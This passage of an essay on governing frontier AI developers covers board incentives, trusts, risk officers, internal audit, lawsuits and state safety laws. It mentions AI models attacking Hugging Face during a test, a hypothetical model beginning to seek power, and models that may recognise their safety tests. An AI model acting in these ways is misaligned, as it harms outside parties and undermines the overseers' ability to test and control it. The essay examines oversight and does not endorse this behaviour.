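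### Profit without shareholders

Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the financial crisis, plausibly because shareholders gain from risky bets when others bear part of the losses. AI developers hold no deposits, but shareholders have the same incentive in any company that could cause more damage than it could pay for. According to a court complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

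Suppose a company worth $1 trillion might cause an accident costing $100 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to the company's shareholders and $1 trillion to society as a whole. A board that thinks only of shareholders would refuse to spend $20 billion on that precaution. This finding therefore carries over to AI developers better than most, and it is the reason Anthropic and OpenAI gave their boards duties beyond serving shareholders.

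*Amoral Drift* argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. Its title is a term from economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how listed companies lose their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers $120 each for shares worth $100 because it plans to save money by polluting. A shareholder might be willing to give up $20 to prevent the pollution, but she owns only one of a million shares, so she sells because refusing would almost certainly change nothing. Managers who expect such a bid pollute first to keep their jobs.

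Nobody can buy control of Anthropic or OpenAI in this way. But both companies paid their staff and suppliers partly in shares, as young companies short of cash usually do. *Amoral Drift* calls these people "superstakeholders", because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees who earn only a salary have reason to prefer a stable employer, but a large stake may lead them to prefer a riskier and more profitable plan. OpenAI's employees sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

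This is a good description of who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, although *Amoral Drift* presents its account of their motives as speculation.

Developers have motives besides money. Bank chief executives apparently did not see the crisis coming, whereas people at AI companies say openly that they fear a disaster. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he said current models posed no such threat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon said Anthropic acts as it does because it believes nobody else would act responsibly, which leaves it "locked in a race".

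If two developers each think their own model would carry a 10% chance of disaster and the rival's 20%, each will conclude that it should finish first. At least one of them is wrong. A board with no shareholders to please can make this mistake as easily as any other, because it still faces competition. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, likewise traced Meta's governance problems to its priority on deploying AI quickly, even though the company had responsible-AI structures.

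### Paying people for safety

If shares push staff towards profit, a company could tie share awards to safety. *Amoral Drift* considers awards that pay out more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has had accidents. The evidence on vesting dates suggests executives respond to such terms. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has lost interest in the mission could set easy targets. *Amoral Drift* favours giving the job to an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust. Three years may also be too short for dangers that surface much later, but researchers with other job offers would not accept a much longer wait.

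A second idea is a bond that pays little interest but converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Conversion would dilute everyone else's stake, so shareholders and staff would lose money if they pushed the company to abandon its mission. The company could also use the money from the bond to pay people in cash instead of shares. But lenders who will accept a low return are hard to find, and AI developers need far more money than such lenders are likely to have.

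### Guardians with legal power and few allies

Legal power was not enough for OpenAI's directors to get their way, and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes an earlier case. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. A year later Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling there permanently, which the directors opposed.

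Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because guardians gain nothing from pursuing the mission and face pressure from founders, investors and staff to give way. Fried and Reiter add that guardians can also do too much, harming both the mission and investors, but their evidence covers only three companies. Their reading of OpenAI also assumes that the board dismissed Sam Altman partly over safety, which WilmerHale's review disputed, and nobody knows whether the company would have been safer had the directors won.

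OpenAI's later experience suggests that guardians may succeed more easily with smaller decisions. The chair of its safety committee has said that nobody resisted the two delays the committee requested. A short delay leaves employees with their shares and their chief executive, so they have little reason to revolt. A year-long halt of the company's best model would threaten the same people as the chief executive's dismissal did, and the committee has not tried one.

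A large majority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the Trust and remove its directors, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch." They expect this threat to keep trustees from taking extreme steps, but it may also keep them from taking necessary ones. Founders and employees, the group of concern in *Amoral Drift*, now hold most of this power. However, the employees with the most votes have pledged the most stock to charity, and so have given up the most personal gain.

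The best evidence that a trust or foundation can work comes from Europe, where foundations own many more companies than in America. *Amoral Drift* cites research that found these companies fairly profitable and better able to resist short-term pressure. Keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers seemed to help.

OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members. A director who doesn't work for a company can still gain from what it buys. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after OpenAI's agreement with California, reports that the company signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after that agreement. It also reports that Altman, Brockman and the independent director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras at the time.

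Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which is closer to the European pattern. But *Amoral Drift* doubted that they would come to feel responsible for the company as owners do, because they serve one-year terms. It also noted that the investors who can sue the trustees would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something dangerous but profitable.

### Risk officers and internal auditors

The banks that controlled their losses best had senior risk officers. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers, and eight described no executive risk officer and received zero on that criterion. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it was unclear whether its Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or challenges other people's. Seven developers received zero for internal audit.

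Banks usually divide these jobs among three lines, as Schuett explains. The people who build and sell products manage the risks day to day. Risk staff advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report directly to the board. The risk officer tells directors how large a danger is, and the head of audit tells them how much to trust that assessment. For example, if a risk officer reported that a model could not help hackers, an auditor might add that the team that built it had also designed the tests and run them in two days.

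Auditors could also help employees who are afraid to report safety concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees a model start to seek power. The research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire her. She could go to the auditors, who do not report to management and can take the matter to the board without making dangerous details public.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what the auditors would examine:

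| What auditors check | Example | How quickly the result goes out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate | Quickly, as users find new ways around safeguards | High |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring catches a misbehaving model and staff respond | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether warnings reach someone who can stop a release | Slowest | Low |

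Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major new model appears about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would catch roughly one release in three. A yearly schedule better suits checks on systems and governance. Those checks are also the most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since an auditor might have asked beforehand who had to be told about the kind of warning that OpenAI's staff dismissed. It is unclear whether the answer would have changed the outcome.

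Supporters of the proposal admit that it has weaknesses. Auditors need to see a developer's most sensitive technical information to judge it well, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Staff auditors are easier to trust with secrets than outside auditors, but they are less independent. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. A company can also complete the formal steps of an audit without changing anything in practice.

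AI developers differ from banks most in the quality of their information about risk. A bank's risk officer can price most of the bank's assets and has decades of losses to study, whereas an AI developer's risk officer has to judge dangers that have never occurred, using tests that the model might learn to recognise. Giving the risk officer senior rank is still worthwhile, because an officer with poor information is even less able to stop anything without authority. But the results from banks probably overstate what the same reform would achieve at an AI developer.

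### The case for outside rules

Some legal scholars think the effort put into corporate governance is misplaced. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, used OpenAI's crisis to argue that boards cannot replace government in managing catastrophic risks. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reported his conclusion that once an AI system is out of control, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He envisioned government controls like those on nuclear proliferation and dangerous biological materials, and thought good corporate governance was useful mainly until such controls exist. Strine (2025), the former Delaware chief justice, also stressed the lasting importance of regulation and warned against letting corporations undermine it.

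Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues instead that corporate law already regulates AI. He points to Musk's case against OpenAI, which centered on charitable purpose and directors' duties. Musk lost, so the example only partly supports the argument. OpenAI's most specific safety promises came from its agreement with California, which public officials obtained by threatening to oppose the restructuring.

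That history also suggests that boards and regulators aren't strict alternatives. Regulators depend on what companies tell them. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code calls for their boards to be responsible for checking that risk management works. Schuett wants both internal audit and regulation, since he doubts that companies will set up internal audit voluntarily and thinks a law may eventually have to require it.

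### Outside checks in 2026

Resignations were the quickest check. Coxon's announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint, and Hubinger confirmed in a reply that the fear was common inside Anthropic. But Coxon also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried about how pressure would affect it later, so the public learned from his departure what insiders believed, but regulators had no breach to investigate.

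Resignations can also leave a company less careful. Fried and Reiter note that some of the researchers most concerned with safety left OpenAI after 2023 and started rival companies. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. One researcher's exit also harms a developer far less than the mass departure that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would have.

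Lawsuits can force a company to respond. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best current ones. The groups are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. To show that they are directly harmed, they say they have had to divert money and staff from other work, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*.

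The complaint relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own leaders. In the Boeing case, a lack of records about safety counted against the directors, which gave boards a reason to discuss danger and write it down. But if frank warnings become evidence for shutting a company down, its lawyers may advise against discussing or recording danger.

A court order covering all five companies would solve part of a problem that no single board can solve, because none of the five would lose ground to the others, but it would not bind developers elsewhere. The legal theory is also untested, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has so far chosen not to regulate. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves, although the Democrats who won control of Congress that month want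 more regulation.

Florida went further in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The company had already slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack, so Florida's motion may not have caused the pause.

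California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first American state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

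Under the California law, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider", which are hard to violate, so the fine may even discourage companies from making precise commitments. The fine is also tiny compared with what a long pause would cost. Publishing the frameworks may matter more than the fine, because employees, journalists and state officials can compare what a company does with what it promised.

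Reporting deadlines also have a gap, because a company cannot report an incident it has not recognised. OpenAI was slow to recognise its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. Independent audits could reduce this problem if auditors examine how warnings travel inside the company as well as the published document. After the attack, OpenAI urged California to add independent audits and shutdown controls to its law, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

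### Few companies, and perhaps no second try

Balsmeier and colleagues studied 713 companies and still could not tell whether independent boards reduced breakthroughs. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they differ in nearly every way, so researchers could not match those that changed their boards with similar ones that did not. If a reform halved each developer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, the chance that five developers would all go ten years without one would rise from 36% to 61%. An accident-free decade would therefore be weak evidence that the reform had worked.

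The possibility of irreversible harm affects the theory as well as the statistics. In Manso's model, trying something new is worthwhile because the manager can return to the known method after a failure. In the earlier example, the advantage of exploring would disappear if one in three failed trials made that return impossible, even without counting harm to anyone else.

Staged funding has the same weakness, since it assumes that a bad early result does little harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when developers are supposed to find problems safely. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries became safer by learning from accidents. Boeing set up its safety committee after two crashes, but an AI developer may not get the chance to make such changes after the worst kind of accident.

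Researchers can count patents to measure innovation, but they also lack a similar measure for harm that was prevented. When OpenAI's committee asked for two delays, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had prevented a disaster or postponed a harmless product. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard even to know how well such a company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

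The new incident reports may give researchers a first set of numbers, but a low count is not a reliable sign of safety. A company that searches hard for problems will find and report more of them than one that barely looks, so ranking companies by fewest incidents would favor the less careful one.
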